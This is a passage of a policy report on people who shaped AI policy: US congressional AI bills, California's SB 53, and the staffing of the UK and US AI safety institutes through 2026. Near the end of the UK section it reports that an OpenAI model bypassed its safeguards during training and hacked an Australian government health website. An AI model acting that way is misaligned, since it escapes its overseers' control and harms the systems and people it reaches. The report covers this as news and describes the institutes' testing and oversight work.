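Four of the five laws apply to the government itself, and three of the five passed inside a larger act that Congress was bound to pass anyway. The bills that put broad duties on companies all failed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does require companies to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's request, as Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch in 2025* (2025) explained, but it deals with a single harm that hardly anyone defends, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The CREATE AI Act would have put no duties on companies, but it stalled too.

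Larger bills failed even when fellows worked for influential members. Lacey Strahm, a 2022 fellow, worked on national privacy legislation for Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then the senior Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The committee approved the privacy bill in July 2022 by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor. Two years later, McMorris Rodgers, by then the committee's chair, had to cancel its vote on a successor bill, according to Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch* (2024).

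TechCongress also says that its fellows supported the AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act, which the Republican John Thune introduced with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in November 2023. The fellow was probably Kelsey Ritchie Frierson, since *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) lists her as working on AI in Thune's office. If so, she was helping with a major AI bill within about five months of arriving. Thune became majority leader in January 2025, but the bill had already lapsed with the previous Congress.

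This report doesn't count work on a stalled bill as a shaping role, because nothing came into force. Strahm and Frierson may have done more drafting than someone who added a sentence to the defence bill, yet only the person who added the sentence would get a time to role. The rule is harsh on individuals, but it reflects what their work changed. It also suggests that an ambitious fellow should look for an office whose member sits on an armed services committee or can otherwise get amendments into the defence bill. Schumer's Insight Forums attracted far more attention than such amendments but produced no major law.

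The text of a failed bill can be reintroduced in the next Congress. Senator Ron Wyden has kept reintroducing the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which B Cavello supported as a fellow in his office in 2021. But when a fellow leaves after ten months, the office loses that person's knowledge of why each definition is worded as it is, which is the best argument for Moore's emphasis on staff jobs.

Two modest, little-noticed laws, the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act, required the budget office to issue guidance on agencies' AI and required agencies to list their uses of it. Trump could revoke Biden's executive order, but these requirements stayed in force, which helps explain why his budget office rewrote Biden's memos instead of withdrawing them. Staff who worked on the two laws probably had a more lasting effect than many who worked on the order.

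### Bills in the states

California passed the kind of AI law that Congress would not. In 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and take responsibility for serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of academics for advice. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, introduced a narrower one, SB 53, in January 2025 to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and build a public computing cluster. The academics recommended more transparency in their final report that June. Wiener then added requirements for large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

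Outside groups can formally sponsor a bill in California, and sponsors often supply draft language and organise support. The Secure AI Project, a non-profit, was one of SB 53's sponsors. Thomas Woodside reportedly worked there after a junior fellowship at CSET, which makes him the most likely example of a former fellow who influenced a state AI law from outside government. He may well have worked on the text, but his job alone doesn't show what he did on the bill, so his influence is probable but undocumented. His fellowship was also at a think tank rather than through TechCongress, whose published lists of its fellows' achievements include only federal work.

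TechCongress is helping to start similar fellowships in state legislatures, with pilots in Michigan, Colorado, Pennsylvania and California, and it hopes to reach all 50 states by 2030. Nine states already have some kind of science and technology fellowship.

Federal action may limit what fellows there can do. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, but Trump signed an executive order against such laws that December, and Republicans in Congress proposed another moratorium in 2026. Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) reported that in March five House Democrats introduced a bill to counter it. One was Don Beyer of Virginia, whose office had taken on a TechCongress fellow two years earlier to work on AI.

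## The founders and first staff of the UK AI Safety Institute

The British government set up its AI institute without a bill, so it never faced the committees and floor votes that stopped most AI proposals in Congress. It published a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023, announced a taskforce in April and made the taskforce a permanent institute in November. Hardly any civil servants had worked on the most advanced AI models when this began, so ministers recruited from a small research field, and several researchers went straight into senior posts.

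### From the white paper to the institute

In the white paper, the government asked existing regulators, such as the one for medicines, to apply a common set of principles to AI in their own fields, and proposed no new law. The taskforce began as a separate project with a mostly economic purpose. Ministers gave it £100 million and called it the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. They told the UK Parliament that September that they wanted it to help the country adopt such models safely.

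Policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced a global AI summit in June 2023, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a one-sentence letter comparing "the risk of extinction from AI" to pandemics and nuclear war. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, briefed Sunak that year on whether AI threatened human existence.

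Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June, reporting to Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, to make clear that it would evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, a week before the summit, according to Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee.

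The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risk. According to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), nine AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release.

The founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology moved the taskforce's safety research into the institute and left the taskforce's original job of finding uses for AI in the public sector with other officials in the department. The institute would not be a regulator, would have no say over whether a company released a model, and would not certify any model as "safe". This probably suited the government, which thought early regulation would harm innovation and could now act on AI risk without asking Parliament for new powers.

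### Why outsiders got the senior posts

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported in September that when Hogarth arrived, the department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. The summit was less than five months away and was to open with demonstrations by his team, which left too little time to train existing officials to do that work.

Hogarth measured his progress by adding up his team's years of experience in frontier AI. The total was three in June 2023, more than 50 by early September, 150 by the end of October and 168 by January 2024, when the team had 23 technical researchers with an average of about seven years. The measure is odd because one senior researcher from a leading AI company adds as much to it as several recent graduates, but it reflected his aim of hiring people the companies would take seriously.

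Few people had worked on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and many of them already knew one another. The department's only researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a Cambridge doctorate that David Krueger was co-supervising, and by September Krueger was helping the taskforce plan its research. Paul Christiano, who had run a safety team at OpenAI, joined the advisory board. The first partner organisations included RAND, through Jeff Alstott. His testimony that month anticipated parts of President Biden's executive order.

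The taskforce could not match industry salaries. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," it wrote in its second progress report, according to Computer Weekly. It could also give new recruits more responsibility than a company usually would. Hogarth recalled that when he and Rajkumar began hiring in July 2023, one candidate doubted that they would ever hire someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director seven months later.

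Hogarth depended on people who knew how government worked, and joked in the first progress report that he was still learning "how to speak 'civil service'". Oliver Ilott, the taskforce's director, came from 10 Downing Street, where he had run the domestic side of Prime Minister Sunak's private office. Earlier he had been a researcher at the Institute for Government, worked on Brexit and led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

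Henry de Zoete was Sunak's AI adviser and led the government's work on the summit and the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that he had been a political adviser to the education secretary, Michael Gove, and then digital director of the Vote Leave campaign. He had also founded a start-up. Matt Clifford, a co-founder of the company builder Entrepreneur First, was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit and vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. He already chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research.

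Hogarth, Ilott, de Zoete and Clifford had spent years in politics, the civil service or technology investing before they entered AI policy. They moved almost directly into roles near the top, much as American political appointees do.

### Jade Leung

Jade Leung had worked on AI policy for years before the taskforce existed. She helped found GovAI at Oxford and was its head of research and partnerships, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. She finished a doctorate on AI governance in 2019. From 2021 to 2023 she worked for OpenAI, first as a policy adviser and then as governance lead, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. Her publications include *Frontier AI Regulation*, on managing the dangers of the most capable models, and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. Evaluating models for such risks became the institute's main job, and she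 had helped make the case for it before the government hired her.

She joined in October 2023, the month Sunak announced the institute. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced that she had become chief technology officer. Her training was in governance, but at the institute she helped build the technical team and plan its research.

Counting from GovAI's official founding in 2018, her time to role was about five years, longer than Saif Khan's or Ben Buchanan's. If she did paid work for GovAI's forerunner before 2018, the figure would be higher and she would fall just outside the definition of an early entrant. For most of that time the job did not exist, because no British body tested advanced AI models until 2023. She was on the senior staff of the first one within a few months of its creation.

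In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made Jade Leung his AI adviser. She replaced Clifford, who had left at the end of July for personal reasons (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025). She kept her job at the institute, splitting her time between the two and reporting to both Starmer and the technology secretary (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). The post was broader than anything in her earlier career as a researcher on extreme risks, and included a good deal of industrial policy. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later credited her with an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine and with the AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has set aside for data centres.

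She gave up both posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair, security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and a part-time visiting fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, was still looking for a new AI adviser in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026).

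### Rajkumar, Commatteo and a Downing Street fellow

Nitarshan Rajkumar came straight from research. He had been a software engineer at San Francisco start-ups and an AI researcher at Mila, a Montreal institute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. His doctoral work examined why deep learning succeeds, especially at large scale, and policy was a side interest. Donelan recruited him as an adviser, and he worked on the summit, the institute and the UK's shared AI supercomputers.

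Rajkumar's starting date is uncertain. Hogarth wrote that he joined the department in April 2023. When Rajkumar resigned in August 2024, he said he had spent two years in the civil service, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) counted time at the department's predecessor. By Hogarth's date, Rajkumar's first AI policy post was a shaping role, so his time to role was zero. By Rajkumar's own account, it was probably under a year.

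When Rajkumar left, Clifford said that few people deserved more credit for the state's progress on AI, and Hogarth said he "did an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen". Hogarth had written much the same in an official report eleven months earlier, before the institute existed. Within a couple of years of leaving his laboratory, Rajkumar was also a vice-chair of the group drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

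Gabi Commatteo, a lawyer with a master's degree in intellectual property and technology law, joined the civil service in 2021 at the culture department, which then handled digital policy. According to her biography in Imperial College London's *Fellows*, she wrote key sections of the 2023 white paper and led a consultation on it with more than 400 stakeholders. She then developed policy for the Bletchley summit, worked at the institute, and led work on a framework for regulating frontier AI that included proposals on legal liability.

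Commatteo's time to role was about two years if the white paper counts, which is as debatable as it was for Lisa Einstein's roadmap at CISA. Her experience also shows how far British AI regulation has lagged behind the institute that Rajkumar helped create, which grew quickly. The government still has no AI bill, so a framework for frontier AI has no legal basis. Commatteo is now head of AI regulation, policy and projects at the medicines regulator, where her team is writing the oversight framework for AI used as a medical device. Unlike the institute, the regulator can keep a product off the market, so she may turn out to have more influence on companies there.

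Ilott, a technologist, joined the institute through the No 10 Innovation Fellowship, which brings people from technology companies, start-ups and universities into government teams. The fellows on its website are mostly well into their careers, and include a former McKinsey product manager and an executive with more than 20 years at Hewlett-Packard, according to the No10 Innovation Fellowship's *Meet Our Fellows*. In the fellowship's *Testimonials*, Ilott describes joining the institute's cyber team and leading its work on testing a frontier model before release. Ilott then led a project on whether models could write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent emails tailored to one victim) and added university-level hacking exercises to the institute's tests.

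Ilott called the first of these projects the world's first pre-deployment testing of a frontier AI system. That can be true only of testing by a government, because the non-profit ARC Evals had already examined OpenAI and Anthropic systems before release, as the taskforce noted when it took ARC Evals on as a partner. Ilott was also writing to promote the fellowship, and he did not name the fellow, so nobody can trace what the person did before or afterwards. Still, unlike most of the first Horizon fellows in Washington, who began at think tanks, the British fellow went directly into the team doing the work and had a leading part in it within a few months of the institute's launch.

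### The dispute over extreme risks

In the autumn of 2023, critics said that people preoccupied with catastrophe had captured British AI policy. The Citizens, a campaign group, investigated the backgrounds of the taskforce's members and warned in *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) that private interests might unduly influence the taskforce and that its members included followers of effective altruism. The campaign group's *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) objected to the focus on "a far-off apocalypse" when AI was already doing harm.

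Some evidence suggests that the taskforce, and the institute it became, gave catastrophic risks priority over AI's effects on society. Of the taskforce's first six partner organisations, at least three (ARC Evals, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety) worked mainly on catastrophic risks. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that two weeks before the summit, Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". In October 2023 the taskforce hired Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, as a research director, but by February 2024 she had gone back to her other projects. The institute's first published test results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemical and biological knowledge, safeguards and autonomy, but not AI's effects on society, which the founding paper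 had listed among the priorities.

The timing weakens the charge of capture. Sunak announced the summit in June, when the department had one frontier researcher, so the taskforce's staff cannot have persuaded him to hold it. The letter on extinction and the heads of AI companies are more likely to have influenced him. The advisory board was also more varied than the research team. Its first seven members included three national security officials, one of them the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

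The government's main reply was that the institute would replace speculation with evidence. In the institute's founding paper, the government accepted that AI was already harming people and called other risks "more contentious". The AI researcher Yann LeCun welcomed the institute because he thought the field was full of "wild speculations". The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* argued that Sunak could be pleased with the result, since television coverage had focused more on driverless cars and cancer cures than on human obsolescence. On conflicts of interest, the taskforce said its staff would follow the department's normal policy and the standard rules on jobs taken after leaving government.

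Later events have supported the first reply more than the second. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The incident was not catastrophic, but it made loss of control over an AI system, one of the four subjects in the institute's original testing plan, no longer seem far-off. The critics' complaint that other harms got less attention still stands.

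Clifford also faced the conflict-of-interest argument that same month. He had told officials by 31 July 2026 that he intended to join Anthropic, and they agreed conditions under which he could go on chairing ARIA, such as staying out of decisions that might benefit the company. His plan became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to ask about his position, and on 6 September he resigned, saying he did not want to distract from ARIA's work. The government let him stay until 6 November under stricter terms, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic, according to a letter to Onwurah from the science minister, McDonald (2026). Stan (2026) wrote in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that MPs wanted to know how officials had cleared the arrangement.

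Clifford had left his Downing Street job more than a year earlier, and ARIA does not test AI models. But the case is relevant to The Citizens' concern because the institute needs people from the companies it examines, some of its founders will naturally go to those companies, and the safeguards depend mostly on officials' judgement.

### The institute and its founders in late 2026

Ministers renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) described this as a retreat from safety. Computer Weekly reported that Hogarth replied that the institute's "focus from the start has been on security" and pointed to a new team on criminal misuse. His account fits the current research better than Fortune's headline, because the institute still studies whether models behave as their developers intend, whether people can control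 them, and whether they can copy themselves or evade oversight.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and more than £15 million to give in grants. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it access to Claude Mythos, the model whose hacking ability alarmed the Trump administration. No other government body outside the United States got access, and the institute published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The same article profiles Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco and now leads the team that attacks the models' safeguards. GovAI alumni were still joining the institute in 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

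The leadership has changed a good deal, and the founders have scattered more than the institute's stable mission would suggest.

| Person | Part in 2023 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Still chair |
| Nate Burnikell | Head of safety in the taskforce | Chief strategy officer |
| Jade Leung | Joined from OpenAI in October | Vice-chair |
| Henry de Zoete | Sunak's AI adviser | Director since August 2026 |
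| Oliver Ilott | Director | Promoted in August 2025 to run AI policy in the science department |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Adviser to Donelan | Left government in August 2024 |
| David Krueger | Helped plan the research | Returned to academia by February 2024 |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director | Returned to other projects by February 2024 |
| Gabi Commatteo | Summit policy | Medicines regulator |

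Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who arrived in early 2024, is still a research director. Irving and Yarin Gal, the taskforce's first research director, are not on the institute's short public list of leaders, but they may still work there.

Most of the founders who remain oversee or manage. Burnikell is the clearest example of someone who rose within the institute. He came from other urgent government projects, including the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees, and later led the institute's technical research teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. De Zoete's return is more surprising because he had been a Conservative adviser. A Labour government took him back as a part-time civil servant in March 2026 and then put him in charge. He replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top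 team* (2026) reported. Comparable American appointees lost their posts when the presidency changed hands. The British institute has outlasted two prime ministers, Sunak and Starmer, and has kept its founding chair throughout.

On his first day in office in July 2026, Burnham abolished the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, and Clifford called the decision "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million.

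On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. The next day he told a committee of MPs that AI might soon develop further with little or no human involvement. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Tom Ough of the website UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken the letter and a cyberattack on the welfare department to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

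Few early entrants have had a clearer effect on a head of government. That influence has not yet led to any duty on companies, which still give the institute access to their models voluntarily. In October, after the government promised stronger protections, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

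## The US AI Safety Institute, the 2023–2024 hiring drive and the change of administration

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. Two days earlier, President Biden had issued an executive order directing agencies to hire AI specialists, a campaign his administration called the National AI Talent Surge. Both efforts were little more than a year old when Donald Trump returned to office. The British institute kept its founding chair, while the American one had three directors between April and July 2026, including one who lasted days and one who is acting.

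### Hiring for the AI Talent Surge

The order created a task force to speed up the hiring. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) describes two powers that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, gave to all agencies. The first, direct hire, let agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants. OPM allowed it for six kinds of AI job, among them computer scientist, data scientist and the much looser "management and program analyst". Agencies used it for about 30% of their AI job advertisements in the first months. The second let agencies make temporary appointments of up to four years, with adjusted qualifications, to carry out the order.

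Neither power helped with pay. The task force accepted that the government could not match private salaries for technical jobs, and OPM could only advise agencies on incentive payments, leave and remote work. Even so, two existing programmes, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the US Digital Corps, received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related jobs in the two weeks after the order. The Presidential Innovation Fellows are senior technologists who advise an agency for a year. The Digital Corps takes people early in their careers for two years and then gives them a permanent federal job, whereas Horizon and TechCongress fellows have to win a job from their host office.

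Agencies and programmes had hired at least 172 people by the end of March 2024. The White House (2024) put the total at more than 200 in July and raised it to more than 250 at the end of October. That is roughly 34 people a month for the first five months and 11 a month for the next seven. The early rate probably includes people whom agencies had been recruiting before the order. Agencies planned to hire at least 500 more by September 2025 and said they would need over 350 beyond that.

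The Department of Homeland Security used direct-hire authority to staff its AI Corps, which aimed for 50 technologists and had more than 30 by October 2024. Their planned work included airport security, cyber defence and combating the sexual exploitation of children. The totals exclude the Pentagon, which planned more than 2,500 hires of its own by the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

The figure of 250 is a poor guide to how many people entered AI policy. Agencies reported their own numbers, and their counts of "AI and AI-enabling" roles included product managers, lawyers and recruiters as well as data scientists. Many of the new staff worked on using AI inside government, for example to shorten waits for Social Security. Only one of the drive's three priorities was regulation and policy, and the task force gave no breakdown. It said some of the first hires had already written policy on the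 government's own use of AI, so a few of them probably helped shape policy within months of arriving.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, found that agencies had fully met all 13 of the order's AI management and staffing requirements due by the end of March, such as setting up the task force. This is good evidence that the administrative structures existed, but it doesn't show whether the people hired would stay.

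### The institute's first leaders

The Commerce Department put the institute inside NIST, its standards agency. In February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi, a career NIST scientist, as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

Kelly had been an economic policy adviser to President Biden. The Associated Press' *Biden Administration Names Director Of New AI Safety Institute* (2024) credits her with "an integral role in drafting the executive order". That is better evidence than exists for most people who worked on the order, although it doesn't show which parts she wrote. Her White House job covered economic policy in general, so her first post mainly about AI was probably at the institute. Her time to role is therefore zero, which is odd because she had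 already helped write the order that gave the institute much of its work. She took the political route, from a job close to the president.

In April Raimondo added five more leaders, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The best known was Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who was to design and run tests of the most advanced models. He had led the OpenAI team that worked on making language models do what people intend, and then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals. Like Geoffrey Irving in London, he went almost directly from technical research to a senior government post.

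FedScoop lists the previous jobs of some of the others. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, ran the AI division of a University of Southern California research institute. Rob Reich, the senior adviser, was a professor of political science. Mara Campbell, the acting chief operating officer, came from another part of the Commerce Department. Mark Latonero led the institute's international work. These were established people with many years of experience, and a junior fellow would have struggled to join them.

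### What the institute did in its first year

In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their major new models before release, and it had begun testing by October. It also published draft guidance to help developers assess and reduce misuse risks, and asked for outside views on AI models built for chemistry and biology. In November it hosted a meeting in San Francisco with similar institutes from other countries. As director, Kelly was responsible for all of this. Christiano's part is harder to identify because the government credited the testing to the institute, not to individuals.

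The institute did this on a small budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. In October 2024, Biden nevertheless issued a national security memorandum that made the US institute the centre of advanced-model testing across the government.

The testing agreements were voluntary contracts between the institute and the companies, so Trump's revocation of the executive order in January 2025 didn't cancel them. It didn't abolish the institute either, but the staff were in a weaker position.

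### The dismissals of 2025

On 19 February 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs at any moment, and that the AI Safety Institute was "gutted" as a result. Fortune (2025) described the institute as "effectively done for". The planned firings covered 497 people, according to Lawfare, out of a NIST workforce of about 3,400. Probationary employees are typically in their first year or two in a job, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* notes that they also include recently promoted staff. The AI Safety Institute was bound to have many of them because it had been hiring for only a year.

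On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 people, about a seventh of the number it had planned. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that carry out the CHIPS Act and that none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) instead describes the 42 as people hired under that law, which could matter because the law also let NIST recruit experts in other technologies. But if Axios is right about the technical staff, the institute's researchers kept their jobs in that round. Both counts come from unnamed sources, and neither accounts for the other 424 people NIST had planned to dismiss, some of whom may have resigned while they waited for a decision.

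When NIST went ahead with its firings, a federal court in California had just ruled that OPM could not order agencies to fire people, and other agencies, including the National Science Foundation, were already taking dismissed staff back.

The people from the Talent Surge seem to have fared much worse. Bennett reported in TIME in April 2025, in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, that most of them had gone, according to several former officials. Many lost their jobs when Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency fired recent technology hires who were on probation or fixed terms. Others lost theirs when Musk's team took over the US Digital Service, one of the drive's recruiting channels. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year, estimated that about 10% were still in government.

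That would be about 25 people. Quirarte knew the group as well as anyone, but she had resigned 23 days into the new administration, before NIST's dismissals. She must therefore have relied on what former colleagues told her, and no official figure confirms or contradicts hers. The line between dismissal and resignation was also blurred in her case. She had worked for several administrations in California and had planned to stay, but found that people in the new federal administration were "operating out of fear".

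Official data cover much larger groups. Over 19,500 federal employees in technology, data and telecommunications left in 2025, according to Briefly's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year*. *The Unraveling of Public Science*, by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the civil service, counts 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health who left between December 2024 and the end of 2025. OPM classes most of those departures as voluntary. The Partnership argues that the administration's actions probably drove many of these people to leave, because they feared dismissal or disagreed with the new policies.

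None of these datasets separates AI staff from the rest, and some have gaps. The Energy Department had 116 physical scientists with less than a year's service in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but the American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes that OPM has hidden the length of service of more than 200 others, so the true fall could be much smaller. Across the government, more than 387,000 people had been fired, laid off or bought out by March 2026, and about 123,000 had been hired, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

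### Appointees, term hires and career staff

The change of administration affected people differently depending on the legal type of their job.

| Type of post | What the holder could expect in January 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | To leave with the president | Left, often for a company, university or think tank |
| Term hire | To serve out an appointment of up to four years | Many lost their jobs within months |
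| Career staff on probation | To become permanent after a year or two | NIST dismissed 73 and had planned 497 |
| Established career staff | A permanent job | Few formal layoffs at most science agencies, but many resignations and buyouts |

Political appointees lost the least relative to what they had been promised. Kelly left in February 2025 and later that year joined Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models her institute had been testing. Tarun Chhabra also went from the White House to Anthropic. These appointees had known when their jobs would probably end, and their experience was worth more outside government than it had been when they joined. Kelly's move raises the question of whether someone who has run a government testing body should go so quickly to a company it tests. British MPs raised a similar question about Matt Clifford.

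Term hires lost more than political appointees did. A four-year appointment that began in early 2024 would have run until early 2028, well into the next president's term, so term hires nominally had more job security than any political appointee, but the government fired many of them almost at once. At least 78 or so of the surge hires started after March 2024 and were still in their first year when Trump took office. The true number must be higher, because some who started in the first three months of 2024 were too. Because the drive hired quickly in 2024, a large share of its people were in the group that was easiest to dismiss in 2025. Anyone who joined the Digital Corps in the summer of 2024 was not due a permanent job until the summer of 2026.

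Established career staff kept their legal protection. OPM's data showed no completed formal layoffs at most science agencies, which lost staff through buyouts and resignations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* found that nearly 90% of the people who left the Energy Department were career staff, and over half of those had served more than five years. The 90% is unsurprising, since nearly all federal employees are career staff, but over a third of the department's new hires were political appointees. These appointees, who will leave with this president, have replaced some staff who had worked under several administrations.

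Lisa Einstein moved from a fellowship into a senior job at CISA but left as early as many appointees did, so she fits somewhere between these groups.

Deirdre Mulligan, who ran the National AI Initiative Office in Biden's White House, told Bennett that the firings would make many people "think twice" about working in government. This is a prediction from a member of the previous administration, but it mattered to agencies because Trump's budget director had just told them, in an April 2025 memo, to recruit people with experience building and running AI systems, roughly the group they had just let go.

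### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. The institute's standards were voluntary and had never limited anyone, but Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the main job was more or less the same. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements, the evaluations and its role as the industry's main contact in government.

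The centre now concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and it assesses Chinese models for security flaws and foreign influence. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This is the centre's second new name, and it followed a September 2026 directive for agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

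The testing agreements have continued since the people who signed them left. Kelly's institute had agreements with two companies in 2024. By July 2026, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the centre was working with five.

### Who runs the centre in late 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, and replaced him within days. A department official said the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The Washington Post reported that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats the Post's account. If the Post is right, Burns lost the appointment because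 he had worked at Anthropic, whereas Christiano's main qualification for the institute in 2024 had been his career at a leading AI developer.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. Fall resigned in July, after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over from Fall as acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Raman still holds both jobs.

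Control of the centre has meanwhile been moving towards the White House. Around April, Lutnick invited the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to them, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Fall seems to have taken charge of an office that two other people were already helping to run, which may partly explain why he left so soon.

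Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre has stopped publishing, which is one piece of evidence for the critics' view. The latest assessment listed on NIST's page covers GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The centre was also losing its director that summer, so the timing doesn't settle the cause.

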